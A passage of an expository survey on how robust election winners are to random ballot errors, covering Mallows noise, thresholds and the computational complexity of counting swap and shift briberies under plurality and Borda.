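| 4 | 400 | 1.5% | 243 (61%) | 291 (73%) |
| 5 | 752 | 0.3% | 399 (53%) | 513 (68%) |
| 6 | 1,130 | 0.04% | 533 (47%) | 671 (59%) |
| 7 | 1,380 | under 0.01% | 612 (44%) | 668 (48%) |

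The weighted averages are 84.7% for Election 1 and 95.9% for Election 2. They differ from the Q(1) values of 80% and 100% because the number of swaps averages one, so many cases have none and some have two or more.

Computing P(φ) exactly is no easier than counting. Multiply P(φ) by Z^n, and the result is the sum of W(r) · φ^r over all distances. For Election 1 with φ = 0.0001, that sum is

1.0008 0036 0111 0243 0399 …

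The digits, read in groups of four, are the counts 8, 36, 111, 243 and 399 from the table. A fast exact method for P(φ) would therefore also solve #Swap-Bribery, and a fast method for #Swap-Bribery would give P(φ). Hogrebe reports a general proof that the two problems are equivalent in this sense.

P(φ) is easier to estimate than Q(r) because it only requires drawing a new version of each ballot. Drawing an election at an exact distance takes longer, noticeably so with more than 20 candidates. This is the main reason Boehmer and colleagues switched from Q(r) in 2020 to P(φ) in 2022.

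### The same noise with more candidates

A fixed value of φ means different things for short and long ballots. The expected number of swaps on a ballot with m candidates is

m · φ / (1 − φ) − Σ i · φ^i / (1 − φ^i), summed over i from 1 to m

For φ = 0.5, the expected number of swaps is about 2.5 with 5 candidates and about 97 with 100. These swaps reverse about a quarter of the 10 pairs of candidates on the short ballot, but only about 2% of the 4,950 pairs on the long one. The expected number of swaps grows roughly in proportion to m, while the number of pairs grows roughly in proportion to m², so for any fixed φ below 1 the ballots become more similar to the originals as candidates are added.

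*Putting a Compass on the Map of Elections* (2021) proposed choosing the expected share of reversed pairs first and then finding the φ that produces it. Later work doubles that share, so that it runs from 0 to 1 like φ, and calls the result norm-φ. The expected number of swaps per ballot is then norm-φ · m(m − 1)/4. A value of 0 means no noise, 1 means completely random ballots, and 0.5 means half as many expected swaps as 1.

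No simple formula leads from norm-φ back to φ, but each norm-φ belongs to exactly one φ, and a computer finds it by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. These are some of the values:

| norm-φ | φ, 5 candidates | φ, 10 candidates | φ, 20 candidates | φ, 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.118 | 0.209 | 0.345 | 0.724 |
| 0.2 | 0.224 | 0.360 | 0.527 | 0.846 |
| 0.5 | 0.504 | 0.653 | 0.784 | 0.946 |

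Within a single election, the choice between φ and norm-φ only relabels the scale, but it matters when comparing elections with different numbers of candidates. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024), in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, explain the difference by what happens when a candidate is added. With a fixed φ, the new candidate goes to the end of the central ranking and is weaker than all the others. With a fixed norm-φ, it is more as if the new candidate had random quality and all the candidates moved closer together. They found that real rankings behave more like the normalized version.

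However, that evidence is about how voters' rankings differ from one another, while a robustness test depends on how a voter's recorded ranking differs from the intended one. A fixed norm-φ implies that someone who ranks 20 candidates makes more than four times as many swaps as someone who ranks 10. This seems plausible for people who are unsure about many similar candidates, but less so for a clerk who occasionally mistypes a line.

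### The 50%-winner threshold

P is a curve, so hundreds of elections are easier to compare with one number for each. The 50%-winner threshold is the smallest norm-φ at which the original winner wins with probability below 50%. A higher threshold means a more robust winner. The threshold applies only to elections that start without a tie.

Boehmer and colleagues (2022) chose 50% because up to that level of noise the original winner is more likely to win than all the other candidates combined. To check whether this choice matters, they compared it with thresholds of 25% and 75% on 800 synthetic elections and found strong correlations, typically between 0.85 and 0.95. Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues (2021), in *Winner Robustness via Swap- and Shift-Bribery*, mention another natural cut-off, the point at which the original winner is no longer the most likely winner.

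The 2020 paper defines the threshold with Q(r) and gives the distance as a fraction of all possible swaps. Completely random ballots reverse half of all pairs on average, so 0.5 on that scale corresponds to a norm-φ of 1, and the older figures must be doubled to compare them with the newer ones. The two versions then agree closely, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 across five voting rules.

In the five-voter example, the thresholds are about 0.83 for Election 1 and 0.93 for Election 2, which is very high for such close elections. With three candidates and ties counted as wins, a is among the winners 45.7% of the time even when every ballot is completely random, so its winning probability cannot fall far below 50%. The argument about being stronger than everyone else combined also fails here, because the three winning probabilities add up to 137% when ballots are completely random. The threshold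 is more informative in the synthetic elections, which have ten candidates and a hundred voters. Ties are rarer there, and each candidate's chance of winning with random ballots is not far above 10%.

### Fifty-one chosen ballots and fifty-one random ones

The worst case and the random case differ much more in large elections. The following calculation is also original. Suppose 10,000 voters choose between two candidates, and a beats b by 5,050 votes to 4,950. With two candidates, a swap reverses a ballot.

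An attacker who reverses 51 of a's ballots makes b the winner by 5,001 to 4,999. Now suppose that 51 ballots chosen at random are reversed by accident. If k of them were for a, the new lead is 202 − 4k. For k = 50 that is still 2, so b wins only if all 51 ballots happened to be for a. The probability is

(5,050/10,000) · (5,049/9,999) · … · (5,000/9,950)

This is about 6.5 × 10^−16, or less than one in a quadrillion, and Q(51) is below 1 by that amount. The worst-case robustness is 51, but almost every election at that distance still has the same winner.

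Many more random errors are needed to put a at risk of losing. Suppose each ballot is reversed independently with probability ε, which is the Mallows model for two candidates with ε = φ/(1 + φ). Each ballot adds 1 to a's lead or subtracts 1, and a reversal changes the sign. A ballot's expected contribution is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2ε, and its variance is 4ε(1 − ε). For n ballots, the new lead has mean 100(1 − 2ε) and variance 4nε(1 − ε).

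At ε = 10%, the lead has a mean of 80 and a variance of 3,600, so its standard deviation is 60. Candidate b wins if the lead is −2 or lower. For the normal approximation, the cutoff is −1, halfway between a tie and b's smallest possible win. That is 1.35 standard deviations below the mean, so b wins with a probability of about 9%.

| Error rate ε | Ballots reversed on average | Mean new lead | Standard deviation | Chance that a loses |
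|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 98 | 20 | less than one in a million |
| 5% | 500 | 90 | 44 | 2% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 80 | 60 | 9% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 60 | 80 | 22% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 0 | 100 | just under 50% |

At an error rate of 10%, the average number of wrong ballots is almost 20 times the number an attacker would need, and candidate a still wins about 91% of the time. Most of the errors cancel out, because nearly as many reversals help a as hurt it.

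The last row shows a limit of the 50%-winner threshold. At ε = 50% the ballots carry no information about the voters, but candidate a still wins or ties slightly more than half the time. The winning probability never falls below 50% at any noise level in the model, so this election has no threshold. In a two-candidate race, the chance of losing at a realistic error rate is more useful.

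## Which other models of random error have been studied, and how much depends on the choice?

The Mallows model starts from one recorded election and makes small changes more likely than large ones. Other models start from the least favorable election, from random votes, or from incomplete ballots. The choice matters a great deal, because Borda is one of the most fragile voting rules in one model and one of the most robust in another.

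### Random swaps in the least favorable election

*On the Robustness of Preference Aggregation in Noisy Environments* (Procaccia, Rosenschein and Kaminka, 2007) uses random swaps to rate voting rules instead of individual winners. The k-robustness of a given set of ballots is the probability that the winner stays the same after k random swaps, each at a random place on a random ballot. The k-robustness of a voting rule is the lowest such probability among all elections with n voters and m candidates.

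They chose swaps for a technical reason. If a computer stores a ballot as one bit for each pair of candidates, an error in a single bit may create a cycle, such as a over b, b over c and c over a, which the computer can detect. If the error doesn't create a cycle, it swaps two neighboring candidates, and the computer can't detect it because the result is still a valid ranking.

For a single swap, k-robustness is the share of the n(m − 1) possible swaps that do not change the winner. It is below 1 for every rule that can elect at least two candidates. A series of swaps can turn any set of ballots into any other, so if the two sets have different winners, at least one swap in the series must change the winner.

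For scoring rules, a lower bound takes only a few lines. A swap can change the scores only if the two places earn different numbers of points. Let a be the number of neighboring places for which this is true. Each ballot then has m − 1 possible swaps, of which at most a matter, so the share that keeps the winner is at least

(m − 1 − a) / (m − 1)

Under plurality, first and second place are the only neighboring places with different scores, so a = 1. Under Borda, all neighboring places have different scores, so a = m − 1 and the bound is zero.

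Borda can be that fragile. With the three ballots a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b, every candidate has 3 points. Suppose the tie-break picks a. Of the six possible swaps of adjacent candidates, four move b or c up and make that candidate the winner. The other two move a up, so a still wins. In the same kind of election with m candidates, a share of 1/m of the swaps keeps the winner.

These are the bounds for ten candidates. Plurality with runoff holds a head-to-head contest between the two candidates with the most first choices.

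| Rule | Single swaps that keep the winner, in the worst election |
|---|---|
| Plurality, veto | 89% to 90% |
| Bucklin | at least 89% |
| Plurality with runoff | at least 83% |
| Copeland | at most 11% |
| Maximin | at most 11% |
| Borda | at most 10% |

The upper limits hold only for suitable numbers of voters, such as multiples of ten. The Bucklin figure holds if the winner still wins when a rival also gets a majority in the same round.

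If a random swap keeps the current winner with probability at least p, whatever the ballots, then k swaps keep the original winner with probability at least p^k. For plurality with ten candidates, p is 8/9, so five swaps keep the winner with probability at least (8/9)^5, or about 55%.

The low figures come from elections that are exact ties, so the table mostly shows how many places on a ballot can break a tie. It is a poor guide to how robust a winner with a comfortable lead is. Shiryaev and colleagues studied the safest possible winners, and there Borda did much better than plurality.

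### When the votes themselves are random

One can also average over elections instead of picking the worst. Suppose there are two candidates and every voter chooses between them by a fair coin flip. Errors then reverse each vote independently with probability ε. As the electorate grows, the probability that the errors change the winner tends to

arccos(1 − 2ε) / π

To see why, count each vote as +1 or −1. A voter's true and recorded votes have correlation 1 − 2ε, and so do the true and recorded leads. In a large electorate, both leads are approximately normal, so they behave like the projections of a random arrow onto two lines that meet at an angle θ, where cos θ = 1 − 2ε. The arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, and its projections have opposite signs for 2θ out of 2π directions. The probability that the recorded winner differs from the true one is therefore θ/π.

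| Error rate ε | Chance that the winner changes |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 6.4% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% |

When the error rate ε is small, the chance of a wrong winner is about 0.64 · √ε, so making errors a hundred times rarer makes a wrong winner only ten times rarer.

When 10,000 people vote by coin flip, a lead of 100 is typical, but about three in ten elections have a lead under 40, and nearly all the reversals happen in those. The average risk of 6.4% is therefore consistent with the earlier example of 10,000 voters, where an error rate of 1% unseated a winner with a lead of 100 less than once in a million. When a winner's lead is known, the average is a very poor guide to that winner's risk.

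When votes are random and there are more candidates, some rules can be far less stable than majority voting. Procaccia and colleagues describe Gil Kalai's family of "chaotic" rules, which rank all the candidates. Under these rules, if a small fraction of voters change their preferences, the new ranking is almost unrelated to the old one.

### From listed votes to a winning probability

A more flexible approach gives each voter a list of possible votes with a probability for each. Conitzer and Sandholm first studied how to calculate a candidate's chance of winning from such lists, and named this the evaluation problem. *On the evaluation of election outcomes under uncertainty* (Hazon, Aumann and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with three voters and four candidates. One candidate has a 73% chance of winning under plurality, but with the same lists a different candidate is the favorite under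 Borda, with a 70% chance.

If 100 voters have two possible votes each, there are 2^100 combinations, too many to check. Hazon and colleagues avoid checking them all by using a dynamic program, an algorithm that solves a problem in stages and stores only what the next stage needs. It adds one voter at a time and updates the probability of each possible set of scores, without recording who cast which vote.

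Suppose the first voter chooses a with probability 1/2, b with 1/3 and c with 1/6. The second chooses a with probability 1/4 and b with 3/4. After the first voter there are three possible scores, and after the second there are five:

| Scores of a, b, c | Probability | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 1/2 · 1/4 = 3/24 | a |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1/2 · 3/4 + 1/3 · 1/4 = 11/24 | a or b |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1/6 · 1/4 = 1/24 | a or c |
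| 0, 2, 0 | 1/3 · 3/4 = 6/24 | b |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1/6 · 3/4 = 3/24 | b or c |

If a coin flip settles ties, a wins with probability 3/24 + 11/48 + 1/48, or 37.5%. The second row already combines two ways of voting, and such overlaps become much more common with more voters.

For any fixed number of candidates, the running time is polynomial in the number of voters, but the number of candidates matters a lot in practice. For plurality elections with two possible votes per voter, Hazon and colleagues could handle 1,100 voters with four candidates but only 100 with seven on a computer with 8 GB of memory. Copeland needs much more memory because the program has to store the result of every head-to-head contest.

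When the number of candidates can grow, the problem is #P-hard even under plurality. The proof turns a matching problem into an election. In the earlier example of Ana, Ben, Carla and their three tasks, the workers become voters and the tasks become candidates, along with two new candidates, "idle" and a. Each worker votes for each of the two tasks they can do with probability 1/3, and for "idle" with probability 1/3. One extra voter always votes for "idle" and another always votes for a. Candidate a wins all ties.

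Candidate a has exactly one vote, so a wins only if nobody else gets two. That happens only if the three workers all choose different tasks. Two assignments do this, each with probability 1/27, so a wins with probability 2/27. Multiplying this probability by 27 gives the number of complete matchings. The same construction works for any number of workers and tasks, so a fast way to compute winning probabilities would also count matchings.

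Sampling avoids the difficulty if an approximate answer is enough. By a standard bound, about 18,500 randomly drawn elections are enough to estimate a candidate's probability of winning to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, however many voters and candidates there are. That is accurate enough to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, but not a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

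### Incomplete ballots and uncertain turnout

Sometimes the uncertainty comes from missing information. Bachrach, Betzler and Faliszewski (2010) considered voters who have ranked only some pairs of candidates and treated every way of completing the ballots as equally likely.

Treating all rankings consistent with a voter's known preferences as equally likely can favor one candidate over another without evidence. Suppose we know only that a voter prefers b to c. With a third candidate a, the possible rankings are a > b > c, b > a > c and b > c > a. Candidate b is first in two of the three, so under this model b gets the voter's plurality vote with probability 2/3 and a with probability 1/3, although we know nothing about what the voter thinks of a.

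Wojtas and Faliszewski (2012), in *Possible Winners in Noisy Elections*, assumed instead that everyone's preferences are known but not who will vote. Let P(i) be the probability that exactly i of the undecided voters turn up, with every group of that size equally likely. Let Q(i) be the probability that candidate p then wins. The overall probability is

P(0) · Q(0) + P(1) · Q(1) + P(2) · Q(2) + …

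This has the same form as the Mallows average in the previous section, with extra voters in place of swaps.

For example, suppose p leads by 3 votes to 2 and four more people might vote, one for p and three for the rival. If a tie does not count as a win, Q(0) to Q(4) are 1, 1/4, 1/2, 0 and 0. If each of the four decides by coin flip whether to vote, p wins with probability 5/16, or about 31%.

Wojtas and Faliszewski found a fast algorithm for plurality. But the counting problem is #P-hard for 2-approval, where each voter gives one point to each of two candidates, because it again involves counting matchings. The workers and tasks become candidates with no points yet, and another candidate, p, starts with two. For each of the six pairs of a worker and a task that worker can do, one possible voter approves both. Candidate p remains the sole winner as long as no worker or task gets two points,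 so the voters who turn up must form a matching. If two of the six turn up at random, p wins in 8 of 15 cases, and if three do, p wins in 2 of 20.

Random withdrawals of candidates are hard to analyze under plurality, because votes for a candidate who drops out go to others. They are easy to analyze with approval ballots, because the other candidates keep the same approvals. A remaining candidate is therefore the sole winner exactly when every rival with at least as many approvals drops out.

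### Three distributions compared

Baumeister and Hogrebe compared computational difficulty under three kinds of uncertainty: random completions of partial ballots, Mallows noise, and a list of possible votes for each voter. They measured the distance between two approval ballots by the number of marks that differ. In the table, "easy" means that a polynomial-time algorithm is known, "hard" means #P-hard, and "few voters" means any fixed number of voters. A candidate who ties for first place counts as a winner.

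| Ballots and rule | Random completions | Mallows noise | Listed votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, any number of marks | easy | easy | hard, but easy for few voters |
| Approval, exactly k marks | hard, but easy for few voters | open, but easy for few voters | hard, but easy for few voters |
| Rankings: plurality, veto, k-approval | hard even for one voter | hard, but easy for few voters | hard, but easy for few voters |
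| Rankings: Borda | hard even for one voter | hard, but easy for one voter | hard, but easy for few voters |

With a fixed number of candidates, every combination in the table is easy. Hogrebe explains that the first two kinds of uncertainty can then be turned into lists of votes, which Hazon and colleagues' program can handle.

The top row is easier because errors there affect each approval mark separately, so one candidate's score gives no information about another's. The probability that p wins can then be found by multiplying, for each possible score s, the probability that p scores s by the probability that every rival scores at most s, and adding the results. This method fails on ballots with exactly k marks, because a mark for one candidate takes a mark away from another. It also fails for listed votes, because the list can make marks depend on one another, for instance if a voter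 will approve both a and b or neither.

With random completions, the problem can be hard even for a single voter, because counting the rankings that fit a partial ballot is already #P-hard. Under 2-approval, however, a single voter always produces a tie between two candidates, so the answer is zero if only sole winners count. Hogrebe reports that in this case the problem becomes hard with two voters.

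*On the Complexity of Predicting Election Outcomes and Estimating Their Robustness* (Baumeister and Hogrebe, 2023) studies both computing the exact winning probability and deciding only whether it is above some value, such as 90%. For these models the yes-or-no question is no easier, since one could find the exact probability by asking about 50%, then 25% or 75%, and so on.

### Why Borda can withstand noise that reverses majorities

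A Pittsburgh charity, 412 Food Rescue, decides which organization receives each food donation. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) built a system that predicts how donors, recipients, volunteers and staff would rank the candidate organizations, and then applies a voting rule to the predicted rankings. Each person had compared about 100 pairs, and the predictions were right for about 90% of pairs. The researchers wanted a voting rule that would usually give the same result with the predicted rankings as with the true ones.

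They modeled the prediction errors as Mallows noise around each person's true ranking. For Borda, they proved that if one candidate's average score is far enough above another's, the probability that noise reverses their order falls exponentially as the number of voters grows. The main reason is that noise rarely moves a candidate far on a ballot. The probability of moving up by s or more places is at most φ^s / (1 − φ), and the same bound holds for moving down. A typical error therefore changes a candidate's score by only a few points, and the errors partly cancel out over many ballots.

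A head-to-head contest depends only on which candidate each voter ranks higher, so moving a candidate by one place on a ballot can turn a vote for one candidate into a vote for the other. Kahng and colleagues used this to prove a result about rules, such as Copeland and ranked pairs, that follow the head-to-head majorities whenever these form a consistent order. For any such rule, there are large elections in which every majority is wide but noise almost certainly changes the ranking.

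This example of their construction uses invented numbers. Suppose 1,000 voters rank ten candidates, and 600 of them rank x first, y second and the other eight in a fixed order. The other 400 rank y first, then the eight in the same order, and x last. With φ = 0.5, noise makes about seven swaps on each ballot.

| | True ballots, x and y | Expected after noise, x and y |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who rank one above the other | 600 and 400 | 403 and 597 |
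| First choices | 600 and 400 | 301 and 350 |
| Borda points | 5,400 and 8,400 | 5,202 and 7,614 |

The 600 voters who prefer x rank y directly below x, and noise reverses that pair on a third of their ballots. The 400 who prefer y rank x nine places lower, and noise almost never reverses that order. Copeland therefore elects x from the true ballots and almost certainly y from the noisy ones. Plurality's winner also changes from x to y about 98% of the time, even though plurality was among the most robust rules in the table for single swaps.

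Borda elects y both times. But this is a success only if y should have won, and anyone who thinks a candidate with 60% of first choices should win will think Borda was wrong both times. Kahng and colleagues acknowledge that the two theorems aren't directly comparable, because a wide lead in Borda points is different from a wide majority.

The results of Kahng and colleagues also don't contradict those of Procaccia and colleagues. The worst elections for Borda that Procaccia and colleagues found were ties, while Kahng and colleagues considered only pairs with a large gap in Borda points. In their simulations with 100 voters and 40 candidates, where the true rankings varied around a single central one, noise up to φ = 0.3 never reversed a pair. More noise reversed some pairs, but reversals quickly became rarer as the gap grew.

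### What if errors are not equally likely or independent?

The main objection to all these models is that real errors have patterns. Voters are more likely to confuse two candidates with similar names than two well-known opponents, and one faulty machine can spoil hundreds of ballots in the same way.

Weighted swaps address the first problem by making some swaps cheaper for a briber, or more likely to happen at random, than others. Giving each voter a separate weight for every pair of candidates requires a lot of data, 45 numbers per voter when there are ten candidates. Weights can also make the computation harder. Hogrebe reports that under k-approval with k ≥ 2, deciding whether a limited number of swaps can make a chosen candidate win is easy when all swaps cost the same, but NP-complete when the cost depends on the candidates involved.

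Listing the possible votes is more general still, because a list can describe any pattern of errors on a single ballot. But ten candidates can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, so a complete list is impractical. To make a short list, someone must decide which votes are plausible and how likely each is. Hazon and colleagues suggest using past votes or samples, which may work for a committee that votes every week but is difficult with secret ballots.

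Another response is smoothed analysis, which Spielman and Teng developed to study algorithms and Hogrebe has proposed for voting problems. An adversary chooses the worst input, and random noise then changes it slightly. The k-robustness of Procaccia and colleagues has the same structure. The approach needs no data about how people vote, though it still needs a model of the noise. Because a guarantee has to hold for the worst election, it can be far too pessimistic about an ordinary one.

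None of these changes makes one voter's errors depend on another's. Hogrebe notes that all three distributions in the comparison assume independent voters, but that group dynamics or large-scale influence could make votes correlated.

Another original calculation shows how much this can matter. It uses the earlier election, in which a beats b by 5,050 votes to 4,950, and assumes that 100 machines each count 100 ballots. Candidate a leads by 80 to 20 on 50 machines, and b leads by 79 to 21 on the other 50. Each machine has a 1% chance of a fault that swaps the two candidates on all its ballots.

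On average, 100 ballots are wrong, the same as with independent errors at a rate of 1%. But a fault on one of a's machines reduces a's lead by 120 votes, which is enough for a to lose, and a fault on one of b's machines increases it by 116. Candidate a loses whenever more of a's machines than b's fail, which happens about 27% of the time, whereas a's chance of losing with independent errors was less than one in a million.

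The dynamic program can handle this case if it adds machines, rather than voters, one at a time. The computation is easy, but it requires knowing which ballots went through which machine and how often the machines fail. If the faults also have a common cause, such as the same software error on every machine, this information isn't enough.

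## How hard is it to count the changes that keep or unseat a winner?

Finding one set of swaps that changes the winner can be easy even when counting all such sets is hard. Boehmer and colleagues (2021) compared the two tasks for plurality and Borda, with every swap at the same price. In the table, r is the number of swaps or shifts and n the number of voters. "Easy" again means solvable in polynomial time, and "FPT in n" means fixed-parameter tractable with respect to n. A candidate tied for first place counts as a winner.

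| Problem | Rule | Deciding | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap bribery | Plurality | easy | #P-hard; #W[1]-hard in r; FPT in n |
| Swap bribery | Borda | NP-hard; FPT in r; W[1]-hard in n | #P-hard; open in r; #W[1]-hard in n |
| Constructive shift bribery | Plurality | easy | easy |
| Constructive shift bribery | Borda | NP-hard; FPT in r; W[1]-hard in n | #P-hard; FPT in r; #W[1]-hard in n |
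| Destructive shift bribery | Plurality | easy | easy |
| Destructive shift bribery | Borda | easy | #P-hard; #W[1]-hard in r; #W[1]-hard in n |

The swap bribery rows are about making a chosen candidate win. Counting is equally hard whether the aim is to elect a candidate or to stop one, because the total number of elections at distance r is easy to compute, and subtracting the number the candidate wins gives the number the candidate loses. The aim does matter for the decision problem. Under Borda, finding the fewest swaps that unseat the winner is easy, but finding the fewest that elect a chosen candidate is NP-hard.

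### Matchings inside a plurality election

Under plurality, only the top of each ballot affects the result, which makes the decision problem easy. Moving a candidate from fifth place to first takes four swaps, for example, so a computer can count the swaps needed to put each candidate first on each ballot. For each score the favored candidate might end up with, a standard method for assignment problems then finds the fewest swaps that keep every rival at or below that score.

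Counting under plurality is #P-hard, as Baumeister and Hogrebe also found for their equivalent model. Boehmer and colleagues prove this by encoding a graph as an election in which the successful briberies correspond exactly to the matchings of size k. The earlier graph, in which Ana and Ben can each do typing or filing and Carla can do filing or phones, is small enough to illustrate the construction. It has eight matchings of size two.

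For k = 2, the election has 16 candidates: the three workers, the three tasks, the favored candidate p, two candidates called a and b, and seven "blockers". There are 48 voters:

| Voters | Start of the ballot | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Edge voters, one for each task a worker can do | worker > task > blockers | 6 |
| b-voters, one for each worker | b > worker > blockers | 3 |
| a-voters, one for each task | task > a > blockers | 3 |
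| Score voters | any one candidate > blockers | 36 |

The score voters bring a to 1 point, b to 5, and every other candidate to 3. The problem is to count the elections at swap distance 6 in which p is among the winners.

Six swaps can't bring a candidate ranked below the blockers to the top of a ballot, because that takes at least seven. So p can't gain any points and wins only if nobody ends up with more than 3. The blockers start with 3 points each, and their combined total can't fall. If a blocker replaced a non-blocker at the top of a ballot, that total would rise, so at least one blocker would have 4 points and beat p.

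That leaves only one way to make p a winner:

1. Candidate b must lose two points, so two b-voters swap b with the worker in second place.
2. Each of those workers now has 4 points. To bring the worker back to 3, an edge voter swaps the worker with a task.
3. Each of those tasks now has 4 points. The task's a-voter swaps it with a.

Each chain of three swaps moves a point from b to a, so two chains use all six swaps. The chains can't share a worker or a task, because only one b-voter ranks each worker second and each task has only one a-voter. The two edge voters who make a swap therefore form a matching of size two. Each of the eight matchings gives exactly one election in which p wins.

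For larger graphs and other values of k, the budget is 3k swaps, there are 3k + 1 blockers, b starts k points above the others, and a starts k points below them. A fast way to count the successful briberies would therefore also be a fast way to count matchings of any size in any such graph. The number of swaps depends only on k, so the same proof shows the problem is #W[1]-hard when parameterized by r. The decision version only requires finding one matching, which is easy.

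Shift bribery under plurality avoids this difficulty because only one candidate moves, so no chains of swaps among other candidates arise. In the constructive form, each voter's final first choice is either the original one or p. In the destructive form, it is either the original one or, if that was the candidate being moved down, the voter's original second choice. A dynamic program can track these two possibilities for each voter.

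### Few voters or few candidates

With few voters, counting swap briberies under plurality is manageable in theory. Boehmer and colleagues' algorithm considers every way to divide the voters into groups by their final first choice, with p's group at least as large as any other. For each division, it counts the ways to reach it with exactly r swaps. Each resulting election fits only one division, so adding the counts gives the total.

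Take the earlier five-voter election with two ballots a > b > c, one a > c > b and two b > c > a. With one swap, three kinds of division leave a among the winners:

| Final first choices | Number of single swaps |
|---|---|
| Three for a, two for b | 5 |
| Three for a, one for b, one for c | 2 |
| Two for a, two for b, one for c | 1 |

The total is 8, which agrees with the count by hand.

In larger elections, the algorithm finds each count by dynamic programming. For each voter, it uses the swaps needed to move the required candidate to the top, then uses any remaining swaps to reorder the others. It adds the voters in a group one at a time, and then the groups, storing the number of ways to reach each total number of swaps. It assigns candidates to groups in a fixed order so that it doesn't count the same election twice.

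The number of ordered ways to divide the voters grows very fast, from 541 for five voters to about 102 million for ten and more than 10^21 for twenty. These counts do not yet apply the condition on the size of p's group. Boehmer and colleagues found none of their fixed-parameter algorithms practical enough for their experiments.

For any fixed number of candidates, the count takes polynomial time, but the exponent in the running time may grow with the number of candidates. In 2021, Boehmer and colleagues left open whether there is a fixed-parameter algorithm, which would avoid this growth. Decision algorithms avoid it by grouping voters with the same ranking and working out how many in each group should switch to each other ranking. However, one such plan can correspond to many elections. If 3 of 100 identical voters switch to the same new ranking, there are 161,700 ways to choose them, and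 each gives a different election. Other plans correspond to different numbers of elections, so counting the plans isn't enough to find the number of elections.

### One voter with unequal prices

The few-voter algorithm requires every swap to cost the same. If prices differ, counting under plurality is #P-hard even with a single voter.

The proof uses free swaps and a budget of zero. Suppose the only voter ranks the candidates p > w > x > y > z. Swapping p with anyone costs 1, as does swapping w with x, or y with z. All other swaps are free. The briber can't pay for any swap, so p stays first, w stays above x, and y stays above z. Six of the 24 orders of the other four candidates meet these conditions, and the briber can reach all six with free swaps.

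Candidate p wins in every case, so the decision problem is trivial. Counting the cases is still #P-hard, because it means counting the rankings that fit a partial ballot. The same counting problem makes random completions hard for a single voter.

Free swaps also make it harder, under most rules, to decide whether a bribery within the budget exists. With a budget of zero, the pairs that the briber can't afford to swap stay fixed, like the known part of a partial ranking. *Multivariate Analyis of Swap Bribery* (2010) points out that deciding whether a bribery exists is then the same as deciding whether someone could complete partial rankings so that a given candidate wins. This is NP-complete for almost all scoring rules and for Copeland and maximin. Under these rules, even approximating the cheapest bribery to within any factor is therefore NP-hard, since an approximation would have to distinguish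 a cost of zero from a positive cost. Under plurality, deciding remains easy.

### Why Borda shift bribery reverses the order of difficulty

Under Borda, destructive shift bribery (moving the current winner down) is easier to decide than constructive shift bribery (moving a candidate up), but it is harder to count when the number of shifts is small. Boehmer and colleagues knew of no earlier election problem in which the destructive version was harder than the constructive one. The two versions aren't entirely comparable, though, because they move candidates in opposite directions.

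The constructive count is manageable because r shifts raise p's score by exactly r points. The rivals together lose r points, so if p can win, at most r of them start above p's final score. Only these rivals have to lose points, and each has to lose a known number.

Kaczmarczyk and Faliszewski give an example of a Borda election with the ballots b > a > c > d, d > b > a > c, d > c > a > b and d > a > b > c. Two shifts, each moving a up one place, raise a from 6 points to 8. Only d, with 9 points, starts with more than 8, so a wins if at least one of the shifts moves it past d. There are eight ways to move a up two places in total, and five of them move it past d.

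In general, a dynamic program adds one ballot at a time and records how many more times p must pass each of the important rivals. With r shifts, there are at most (r + 1)^r combinations of these counts, which is 64 for three shifts but about 26 billion for ten. *Prices Matter for the Parameterized Complexity of Shift Bribery* (2015) had already found the decision version fixed-parameter tractable in the number of shifts for Borda and maximin, but W[1]-hard for Copeland.

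In the destructive version, several rivals may be close enough to overtake the winner. To decide whether the winner can lose, we can check the rivals one at a time and stop when one succeeds. But we can't count the ways the winner can lose by adding the rivals' separate counts, because that would count twice any election in which two rivals overtake the winner.

### Subtracting the counts of two elections

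The proof that the destructive count is hard also uses matchings. It compares two almost identical elections, and the same small graph with k = 2 illustrates the comparison.

The current winner, d, starts with X + 6 points, for some number X, and has X points after six shifts. The three workers, the three tasks and another candidate, p, start with X − 1 points each. There is one edge ballot for each of the six pairs of a worker and a task:

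d > worker > task > p > others

On every other ballot, enough weak candidates are ranked right below d that six shifts can't move d past p or any worker or task.

A candidate needs X + 1 points to beat d, so d has to pass that candidate twice. Passing p on one edge ballot takes three shifts. Passing p twice therefore uses all six shifts on two of the six edge ballots, and there are 15 ways to choose those two.

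In 7 of the 15 choices, the two ballots have a worker or a task in common. Then d also passes that worker or task twice and would lose even without p. In the other 8 choices, which are the matchings of size two, only p beats d.

The number of ways for d to lose is therefore A + 8, where A is the number in which d passes some worker or task twice. A is hard to compute directly, so Boehmer and colleagues cancel it out using a second election, in which one edge voter ranks p one place lower. Now p has only X − 2 points and can at best tie with d, who still counts as a winner. The second election has exactly A ways for d to lose, and subtracting these from A + 8 leaves 8.

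For general k, d moves down 3k places, the workers and tasks still start with X − 1 points, and p starts with X − k + 1. Anyone with a fast method for counting destructive shift briberies could run it twice and subtract the results to get the number of matchings of size k.

### Why few voters don't help under Borda

Counting is also #W[1]-hard for both forms of Borda shift bribery when the parameter is the number of voters. For the destructive form, the proof reduces from counting the ways to choose one person from each of h departments so that no two of the people chosen have quarreled, which is #W[1]-hard in h.

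The people and the quarrels become candidates. Each department has two important ballots, which list its members in opposite orders, with each member next to the quarrels that involve them. Candidate d starts near the top of both ballots. If d stops at the same person on both, d passes every member of the department once, that person's quarrels twice, and the other members' quarrels once.

A quarrel involves two people from different departments, so d passes it twice, plus once for each of the two who is chosen. The quarrel starts three points below d's final score, so d loses if d passes it four times, which happens exactly when both people are chosen. The number of elections in which d still wins therefore equals the number of acceptable choices.

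The election has many candidates but needs only about four ballots per department, so counting the changes that keep or unseat a winner can be hard even in a Borda election with few voters. Boehmer and colleagues note that the same proof works for Borda swap bribery.

### The case left open in 2020

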